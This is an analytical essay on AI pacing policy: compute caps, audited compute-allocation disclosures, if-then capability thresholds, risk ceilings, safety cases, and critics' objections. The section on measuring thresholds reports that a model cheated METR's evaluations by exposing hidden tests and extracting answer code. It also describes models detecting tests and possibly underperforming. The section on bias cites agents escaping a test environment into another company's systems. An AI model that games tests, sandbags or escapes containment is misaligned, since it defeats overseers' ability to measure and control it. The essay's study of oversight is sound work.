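Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer. In the simulation, it reduces the risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. Halving the cost of monitoring helps more, and the agreement could then last almost until the planned restart in month 36.

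The results depend just as much on the assumed risks. The game assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under cooperation and 40 percent in a race, whereas Gan's own simulations produce 2.3 and 80 percent. With the simulated figures, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can be sustained from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of the baseline 75 percent, the threat is credible at once, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately.

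Other estimates would change the follower's position in the example. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about seven months behind by release date, and perhaps nine months behind in total because American companies hold back their best models. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American companies have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Under Gan's square-root rule, a follower with a sixteenth of the compute would do its own research at a quarter of the leader's speed, about twice what the example assumes. In Gan's closest variant, cooperation ends in month 8. A nine-month lead would push that date back again.

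The example also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a frozen leader. But once ahead, the follower has nobody left to learn from, and in the simulation a leader that waits out the whole 36 months still reaches the final milestone first. If only reaching that milestone first matters, the follower gains little by breaking out, and its shrinking catch-up time need not end the agreement. The shrinking catch-up time is therefore better supported than any of the dates, because it follows directly from compute growing while capability stands still.

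### A cap on the share of compute used for research

Companies could start slowing down without waiting for a treaty. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that they first publish audited reports of how they use their chips, called verified compute allocation disclosures, and then limit the share of compute that goes to capability research.

To produce a report, a company logs who ran each job on its chips, on what hardware and for how long. AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs into categories. Anything that helps make models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also serves safety. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category. An independent auditor checks the result. In the proposal's illustration,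 a company that uses 66 percent of its compute on capability research cuts that share to 20 percent, and the share serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips needs audits of how companies allocate their compute. Otherwise, a company could obey a rule on the chips that auditors see and break it on the others. He also thinks it would be a mistake to delay only training runs, because researchers would keep improving their methods. The resulting "software overhang" could cause a burst of progress once training resumed, or rivals could steal it.

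Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, or rapid progress that feeds on itself as AI takes over AI research, by about a year. They call the estimate rough. For a similar cap in August, the AI Futures Project used its forecasting model with the median assumptions of two of its members, and assumed that the required safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

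Gan's assumptions give a similar figure with a simpler calculation. If a company's compute doubles every six months and the share used for research is cut from 66 percent to 15, research compute returns to its old level in just under 13 months, so the company never falls further than that behind its old schedule. A cap set at a fixed percentage therefore causes a fixed delay, and a longer delay would require a cap that keeps getting tighter. According to *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models of this kind may somewhat understate the delay because they ignore advances that require a company to train a new model from scratch on its reduced compute.

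The delay also depends on honest reporting. In the supplements to the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen judge that their basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent despite that incentive, but this is an estimate for a system that does not exist yet. If the error is 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent. On the same assumptions as before, the longest possible delay would then fall from 13 months to 10.

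Two of the loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen are research done on compute outside the company and capability research that staff label as something else. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports in documents where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 covers and later in financial disclosures.

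A constant cap may also delay AI at the wrong stage. The AI Futures Project concedes that most of the delay would come while AI is still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, because the risks are higher and more capable AI can help with safety research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the Substack writer felipecalerof makes the same objection to pauses and prefers several layers of limits that change over time.

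However, saving the delay for later can be dangerous for a country that acts alone. In Gan's simulations with a racing follower, a monthly risk ceiling slows the leader mainly at the end and lets the follower catch up just as the systems become most dangerous. The chance of catastrophe rises from 80 percent to 97 percent. A constant 5 percent research share, with 25 percent for safety, lowers it to 41 percent. A late slowdown is therefore much safer if the rival has also agreed to it.

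### Plan A and the compute that builds up

Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's proposed halt or Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries declare their compute, let inspectors audit their data centers, train models only in audited clusters, and make their AI research public.

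Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example. Plan A stops at a much higher level of capability, so the two are not directly comparable, but compute keeps growing in both. At Gan's rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares pausing while compute grows to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable structures. The additional chips could help with safety research, but if the agreement collapsed, they would make an intelligence explosion much faster. The AI Futures Project recognizes this danger and proposes to address it through what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

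A more direct remedy would be to install fewer chips. In Gan's model, the window stops shrinking if compute stops growing, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let its council limit chip production. Slower growth might also delay dangerous models before any pause begins. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combined a model of AI progress with OpenAI's forecasts of its spending. In that illustrative calculation, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 if compute grows more slowly. But companies with fewer chips would earn less during a pause.

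### Keeping the ability to stop later

Governments that see no need for a cap today may want one later, and by then it may no longer work. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, in four groups: loss of control over chips, methods that make a compute limit ineffective, the creation of catastrophically dangerous models, and political obstacles. Barnett expects any restraint lasting more than a few months to need limits on research as well as on compute.

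These developments can cause one another, and many of them can lead someone to develop a dangerous model. In Barnett's table, eight of the other fourteen can do so directly. That is very hard to undo because even an honest government that deleted a model would have no known way to prove to a rival that it no longer exists. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that can substantially help to develop a harmful successor, and AI companies are already trying to automate their research. If a cap lapses long enough for one such model to appear, restoring the old limit on training will not be enough.

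Political support can also weaken while a cap is in force. People and businesses come to depend on AI, investors pay for data centers on the assumption that progress will continue, and companies use their growing wealth to lobby against restraint. Continued use of existing models, which Barnett would permit during a halt, gives that dependence time to grow. A war between the United States and China, or the spread of advanced AI to more countries, would make an agreement harder still.

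Barnett warns there may be no visible point of no return, and concludes that governments should act early. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips are too many. The same uncertainty means nobody can say how much time is left, so the argument for acting now depends largely on the early steps imposing little burden.

He recommends five, none of which would stop AI development:

- finding existing chips, requiring new ones to report their location, and steering small buyers towards cloud services
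- keeping chip production concentrated through export controls on manufacturing equipment
- funding monitoring that can withstand attacks by states
- requiring companies to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and protecting whistleblowers
- starting talks between the United States and China, for example by exchanging the locations of large data centers

In Gan's terms, the first three could make monitoring cheaper, which is one of the changes that extend an agreement most. Fist, Khan and colleagues also support this kind of preparation in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, though they are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They want governments to develop verification technology and prepare for talks now, because they think their preferred form of pacing would otherwise be impossible to carry out.

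## The case for tying limits to measured capability or risk

The best argument for a capability cap is that it limits the danger itself. A harmless model passes a test of the finished system however much compute went into training it, and the test also covers abilities that a model gains from better methods, extra tools or more computing time when it runs.

Testing the model itself protects a capability cap from two of the failures that threaten a compute cap. A company can't get around the limit by training more efficiently or by moving work into training stages that compute rules don't count, because the resulting model faces the same test either way.

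A capability cap may also be easier to accept. Until a model shows the dangerous ability, the developer only has to run the tests. If the ability appears, the developer can continue once it has built the required safeguard, so it has a reason to start on safeguards early. If a government or a company's board has to order a stop, it can point to something the model has done, which is easier to defend to voters or shareholders than a count of the operations used in training.

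### The if-then form

An if-then rule names a capability that a test can detect and a safeguard the developer must have once a model reaches it, and it requires the developer to stop if the safeguard is missing or fails. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of company policies built on such rules. METR's later survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve of these policies.

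Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one such rule in use. It applies to "models of Sol capability or higher" when they use tools during evaluation or reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Under the rule, a monitoring system looks for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to get around restrictions, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

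The monitoring rule can stop one activity without stopping the whole model. The thresholds in OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, are broader and describe how dangerous a model is in a field such as cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The monitoring rule's threshold is the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already built, so somebody has to decide whether a new model is at least as capable.

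### A ceiling on risk

A list of dangerous abilities can leave one out. A risk ceiling avoids this by limiting the estimated chance of catastrophe from all causes, for example to the 1 percent a month that the AI Futures Project suggests. Gan models such a ceiling in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The monthly hazard, or rate at which catastrophe threatens, is

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

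where h is the danger of running the current model for a month, k is the danger in each unit of new capability, v is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. When the hazard reaches the ceiling c, the company must slow down to

v = (c × e^S − h) / k

and it moves the freed compute into safety research. As safety knowledge grows, the company may speed up again. But if the current model is dangerous enough by itself, even a company that has stopped all development is over the ceiling.

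Gan's scenario again covers the 18 months of full-speed development after the Automated Coder, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20. The monthly ceiling is 0.0492 for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each. They would not reach it until month 13 at full speed.

The table compares this ceiling with other rules. Gan sets each rule to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, because a rival might catch up in about that time. The minimum shares reserve 25 percent of compute for safety research and most of the rest for customers, leaving 7.7 percent for capability research in the main scenario.

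| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research half as productive | Safety research improves with more compute | Range over ten scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for safety and customers | down 58.6 | down 34.7 | down 70.9 | down 15.3 to down 70.9 |
| Pause, with freed compute in safety research | down 54.8 | down 35.0 | down 67.8 | down 20.8 to down 67.8 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | down 12.3 | down 8.2 | down 16.6 | down 6.4 to down 16.7 |
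| Risk ceiling | down 10.5 | up 20.8 | down 73.7 | up 24.5 to down 73.7 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the chance of catastrophe from a baseline of 75 percent. The ceiling does slightly better than the minimum shares in two of the ten scenarios, where safety research becomes much more productive as models or compute grow. In four of the ten, the ceiling makes catastrophe more likely than having no rule.

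The ceiling does badly because it acts late. Safety research done early protects every later model, but the ceiling requires none until month 13. It then prolongs the stage when merely running the models is most dangerous. Low monthly risks can add up, so a company that kept to this ceiling for 30 months could still run a total risk of up to 77 percent. Gan notes that a limit on total risk would give a direct guarantee.

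However, these results assume a company that waits for the ceiling to bind. A company that prepared for it could put all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months. Because compute keeps growing, it could then follow its original development schedule a year late with an eighth of its compute and use the rest for safety research. Its chance of catastrophe would be 2 percent, against 64.5 percent for the company that waited. Its customers would get nothing for 30 months, and Gan estimates this loss at 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years. So a limit that binds only when danger appears works much better if companies act well before it binds.

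Even early preparation works only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both the hazard within the ceiling and the delay within 12 months.

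This uncertainty affects how long a ceiling would last. Minimum shares delay development by the same amount however well safety research goes, but a ceiling fixes the level of danger, so the delay depends on how well the research goes. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the ceiling in the main scenario delays development by 25 months; if it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months. A government that expected its rival to catch up in a year would then have to raise the ceiling or give up the lead. The pressure to withdraw the limit would therefore be strongest when safety research had gone worst.

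The ranking of the rules depends as much on judgement as on calculation. The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, while Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules, that the danger ends when development is complete, and that outside assessors can measure the hazard.

### Whether anyone can measure the line

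Nobody can measure that hazard directly, so assessors would have to infer it from tests of what models can do. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

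METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. If a rule required development to stop at 40 hours, or one working week, these central estimates would put Sol below the limit under METR's usual scoring and above it under either alternative. The 95 percent intervals are also wide, at 5 to 40 hours for the lowest figure and 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work) for the middle one. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

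It isn't obvious which scoring a cap should use. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the programming, but it has shown some skill at getting past restrictions, an ability a cap might be meant to limit. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so two honest laboratories could get different results from the same model.

The test suite was also running out of suitable tasks. After discarding attempts that involved cheating, METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts the suite. When a model can do nearly everything in a test, the result shows only that its ability is above some level. The test could never trigger a cap set higher than that level, however capable models became.

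Models can also recognize when they are being tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this defeats oversight based on disclosure because recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behavior, and that access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass a safety check, and one that deliberately underperforms could stay below a capability threshold. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, but did not report that it hid its abilities. METR may become more worried if later models show far fewer signs of misbehavior, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

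Cheating and test awareness distort the results of existing tests, but Al Ramiah and colleagues are more concerned about dangers that nobody has written a test for. Aviation regulators can estimate risk from a long record of known failures, but advanced AI is new and may fail in unpredictable ways. They therefore prefer compute as the main trigger for a pause. OpenAI's experience supports part of their argument. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) disclosed that limited internal use of a long-running model had produced new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Tests can improve this way, but only after a model that behaves dangerously exists.

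These problems matter less when a model is far from the threshold. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence may well be enough to show that a model is far below a very high threshold, but it would be much weaker for a model close to the threshold, when a company would have the most to lose from stopping.

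### Who decides when the result is unclear

If a test doesn't clearly show which side of a threshold a model falls on, someone has to decide, and under voluntary policies that is usually the company. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), these decisions may go to its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. All of these people belong to the organization that a delay would hurt.

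In Gan's scenario, halving the hazard takes 2.9 months of safety research with all of a company's compute, so two assessors whose estimates of the hazard differ by a factor of ten would disagree by nearly ten months about how much research is needed. The company has a strong reason to prefer the lower estimate and may be able to defend it honestly. If that estimate is wrong, the company will have circumvented the cap without breaking any written rule.

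A compute cap leaves a developer less room to dispute whether it crossed the limit. Once a rule settles which operations count, the total can be checked against records, and a developer that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP cannot claim it probably stayed below 10^25. The cap may be a poor guide to danger, but it is easier to enforce against an unwilling company.

### Putting the burden on the developer

Supporters of capability caps can answer that an unclear result should count against the developer. Under precautionary classification, a company treats a model as dangerous until it has good evidence that it is not. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that in December 2025 OpenAI was already planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a "high" risk. The company went further in August 2026, when it decided that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Help Net Security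 reports that OpenAI then extended its monitoring rule to all use of Astra with tools, without waiting for proof of those capabilities.

This removes the incentive to leave a test inconclusive. It also makes a capability cap less attractive, because the limit now applies before anyone has demonstrated a danger. The stricter standards for Astra and other frontier models caused significant costs and delays at OpenAI, and a company can abandon precautions it adopted voluntarily.

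Outside evaluators could make the judgement instead of the company if they were independent enough. METR's work on Sol shows that current arrangements fall far short of that independence. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its written reasoning, and OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. It also thinks that testing before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

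A law could give evaluators that access and the right to publish. OpenAI supports mandatory national rules based on capability, as its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

Safety cases go further by making the developer argue for permission to continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea earlier, before a company starts or continues a large reinforcement learning run. This fills a gap in company rules, because the risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has released and, for certain risks, to models it uses internally.

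*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's guidelines would work. The training team makes a case explaining how it will keep the model aligned, contained and monitored, and checks whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report on flaws in the case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. It also pauses if someone discovers a new flaw that might invalidate the case.

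Under this procedure, a measurement as uncertain as METR's would be a reason to stop until the company had better evidence. The automatic pause is useful because it takes effect without anyone making an unpopular decision. The veto is less secure, since the people who hold it work for the company and are under the same competitive pressure as their colleagues. A safety case also depends on the tests behind it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. By November it said it had started using them.

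Shared rules might reduce the competitive pressure on the people making these decisions. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has suggested a series of thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. It would judge when a model reaches a threshold by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity depends less on having enough long tasks to test with, but it is a less direct measure of any particular danger.

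OpenAI wants the first of these checks to test how well people can monitor a model. This would address test awareness more directly than another capability test, because a developer would have to stop when it could no longer tell what its model was doing, even if the model had shown no dangerous ability. The proposal does not yet specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

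## The case against relying on caps

Some critics would still doubt caps even if monitoring and tests improved. Some think compute is the wrong thing to measure. Others accept that a compute limit might hold for a while but worry about what happens when it breaks, or about who profits in the meantime. Many critics want AI regulated in some other way, and a few work for companies that a cap would affect.

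### A number that misfires in both directions

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in an essay. Ansari quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) is a briefing for policymakers based on the essay.

Cohere disputes two assumptions behind compute thresholds, that more compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous. On the first, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to pick out cats in images, and a year later researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors. Falcon 180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters, performs worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. On the second, Cohere argues that much of the danger depends on the training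 data and on where people use the model, since an error in a search of historical records matters less than one in a summary of a patient's notes. It compares a compute threshold to judging electricity by its wattage without considering whether the current powers a refrigerator or flows through a dangling live wire.

A fixed compute threshold can catch harmless models and miss harmful ones. Models that work in many languages, such as Cohere's, need extra compute for each language, so they reach the threshold sooner without being any more dangerous. But a small model trained on harmful data stays below it.

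Later work has added to the first complaint. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that every threshold regime it surveyed counts training compute and none imposes a duty on inference, although newer systems gain part of their ability there. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference uses about four times as much compute as training, and recommends including inference in any measure of performance. Fine-tuning is even easier to miss because it typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, according to Ansari.

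Cohere was writing about trigger thresholds, and false alarms do more harm under a cap. But the case for a cap requires only that the most dangerous models be impossible to build below it, and Cohere's examples of missed models are weaker evidence against that. They rely on parameter counts, which leave out the amount of training data, even though training on more data also takes compute. Llama-3 also benefited from newer methods. With the methods of any given year, a developer with much more compute can usually still train a better model, so a cap could prevent some harm even though it ignores what the compute is used for.

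The examples show why Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise a ceiling quickly. Such revisions answer the objection only if regulators can lower the ceiling about as fast as researchers improve their methods. Regulators could also apply the limit to inference, since heavy use often requires a cloud provider that can check its customers, but this would also restrict a great deal of ordinary business.

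Part of the disagreement is about which harms matter. Cohere feared that thresholds would draw safety staff away from bias and misinformation towards "hypothetical and un-evidenced risks". A cap does nothing about bias, but the other risks are less hypothetical than they were in 2024. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* recounts how a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment in 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

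### Brittle limits and the case for resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should treat AI as they treated electricity or the internet. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay on this view, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They call a technology "normal" even if it transforms society, but they reject the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

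Kapoor and Narayanan's argument against restriction is clearest in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands, and they call it brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The core techniques of AI, by contrast, are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rival states to match the frontier within months. One discovery that made training cheap could defeat the policy, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences.

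Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the restrictions to grow. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict models with published weights, then paid access to companies' own models, and then perhaps license each release. They want supporters to say in advance where the restrictions would stop. They add that, unlike the nuclear regime, this one would need rebuilding every few years, because other digital technologies with dangerous uses will follow AI.

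Critics of relying on caps would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Automated tools that find software flaws have outperformed human experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them to repair their own systems, which they could often access better than attackers could. In biology, governments could screen orders for synthetic genetic material and track dangerous substances. These measures work wherever the threat comes from, including a model trained in secret.

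Resilience also has weak points, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit several. In the early years of the internet, before defences improved, 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites. Resilience also needs money and coordination from many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at both. Most of their examples concern people who misuse AI. Patched software and screened orders would also limit the damage from a system that escaped its developer's control, but they might not be enough if that system were far more capable than its opponents.

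The argument also depends heavily on followers being close behind the leaders. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) likewise puts the gap at only a few months. But the followers have been learning from the leaders, a process Gan calls diffusion, so the small gap does not show how fast anyone would advance if the leaders stopped.

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, from November 2026, predicts that Chinese models will stay close behind unless the United States gets better at denying China advanced chips, which implies that chips still make a difference. Limiting chips restricts the training of a frontier model much more than the running of a finished one. The brittleness argument is therefore strongest against attempts to contain models that already exist, because one leaked copy can permanently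 end the policy. A cap on training avoids that risk if it prevents the model from being trained. A country with plenty of chips that stayed outside the agreement could defeat either policy.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time", though they still expect capable models to remain widely available. This brings them fairly close to people who want a temporary cap. A government could use a cap to gain a year or two to strengthen hospitals, power grids and biological screening, but they warn that it might not use the time for that work.

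### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Kapoor and Narayanan cite an earlier attempt to keep a digital technology scarce. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption and proposed that encryption products include a way for officials to read private messages. It also criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed encryption source code on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions.

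Solicitors Journal (2026) says US export controls on encryption failed because encryption was freely available around the world. Once foreigners could get it elsewhere, the controls put American companies at a disadvantage without making the country safer. Internet connections now routinely use encryption methods that would have been illegal to export from the United States in the 1990s.

The journal made the comparison after a US directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models, and it describes two differences. Companies run their frontier models on their own computers and sell access, so they can cut a customer off. Even a thief with the weights would usually need a data center to run the model. Neither protection is complete, because states have data centers and open models often match larger closed ones some months later on much cheaper hardware. According to the journal, a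 well-resourced criminal may soon be able to run an open model as capable as Mythos 5, one of the two models Anthropic disabled.

The history of encryption controls is a good guide to limits on releasing or exporting AI models but a poor guide to limits on training them. Encryption controls were meant to stop people from copying code that already existed and was short enough to print on a shirt, whereas a training cap is meant to stop them from making a new model, which takes thousands of chips running for weeks. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, the comparison is closer, because others can then copy the model too.

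The consequences of failure also differ. Ending the controls on strong encryption did far more good than harm, because it became the basis of online banking and commerce. That doesn't give us reason to expect the same if a cap on dangerous AI fails.

### Progress that builds up behind a cap

A cap that holds can still cause trouble when it ends, because developers could then use the improved methods and chips that had accumulated in the meantime. Lifland worries about the methods in this overhang, and Forethought worries about the chips. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because computers, modems and networks were already in place.

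Suppose a cap freezes the size of the largest training run for two years. Assuming the rates given earlier continue, training compute would have grown fivefold a year without the cap, and the efficiency of methods improves threefold a year with or without it. By the end of the second year, better methods have made the best legal run equivalent to one with nine times the original compute. If the cap then ends and the chips are ready, the next run can also be 25 times larger. Without a cap, the two rates together give a fifteenfold gain each year, so a 25-fold jump is about 14 months of ordinary progress in one step.

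The new model is no further ahead than it would have been without a cap, since 9 × 25 and 15 × 15 both equal 225. The cap has delayed everything until that moment. But developers have skipped the models in between, which might have revealed new kinds of failure while those failures were still manageable. The overhang makes a cap worse than no cap only if that lost experience outweighs two years of extra preparation.

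The jump depends on several conditions, the first being that companies keep adding chips. Maya Mikhailov, head of the AI company Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models anyway. If so, sales of existing models could pay for new data centers, and companies might well keep adding chips. But those chips would be serving customers, and a company would lose revenue by moving them to training. If a treaty also froze the number of chips, the 25-fold jump would shrink to whatever companies could gain by moving chips from other work.

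The stored ideas must also work at full scale. Researchers under a cap can test new methods only in small runs, and some will work less well than expected in large ones. Developers might need several large runs to find out which, and that would spread the jump over a longer period.

Finally, the overhang argument assumes that the cap ends suddenly. If regulators let the ceiling rise fivefold a year from the end of the second year, models would improve at the old rate and there would be no jump, however many spare chips existed. But regulators would have to keep enforcing the ceiling while companies owned many times the compute it allowed, and every new chip would make breaking it more attractive. The overhang argument therefore applies mainly to caps that collapse. It is a good reason to limit chips as well as training and to agree in advance on how to lift the cap, but a weaker reason to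 have no cap.

### Whom a cap restrains and whom it protects

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier". The heads of several rival companies supported him, and critics immediately asked who would benefit.

People at smaller developers think a freeze or slowdown would favor the leading companies. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs and whose model he estimates is about six months behind the best. He argues in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that a freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, calls a privately coordinated slowdown "not a neutral safety policy", because it would lock in the advantages of the few companies with the most compute, capital and customers.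 Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that large companies can pay for compliance more easily than new ones. Mikhailov also sees a financial motive for the leading companies to slow down. Training costs billions, so they could earn more by selling the models they already have, and a slowdown might bring rules against the open and Chinese models that undercut their prices.

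Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects that Amodei's company is winning the race and should not be trusted to referee it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are effective only through the threat of serious government penalties. This last objection is an argument for a stricter limit with the force of law.

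Whether a cap protects the leaders depends heavily on its design. A freeze on all training preserves every gap, as Bellamy fears. A ceiling on the size of training runs stops the leader first and lets a company six months behind catch up. A limit on the share of compute that goes to research falls in between, since a company with ten times as many chips as a rival keeps ten times the research compute. Even under a ceiling, the leaders would keep their customers and capital, so Frosst's objection would not disappear.

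The opposite complaint is that a cap holds back only those who obey it. Amodei's answer, as quoted in The American Conservative, is to regulate all American frontier companies, including unwilling ones. Under a common rule, no company has to slow down alone.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. A firm that slows to speed g while its rival continues at full speed gives up profit growth of (1 − g) × α. If both slow to g, each gives up only (1 − g) × (α − β).

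These two amounts divide the levels of risk into three ranges. Suppose g is 0.5, α is 0.4 a year and β is 0.3. If racing carries an effective disaster rate below 0.05 a year, the firms race. Above 0.20, mutual racing is no longer stable, because a firm with a lead would slow down even if its rival did not. Between the two, each firm does what it expects the other to do. A common rule could do the most good in this middle range, because it could settle what each firm expects. Below the middle range, only enforcement would keep the firms from racing.

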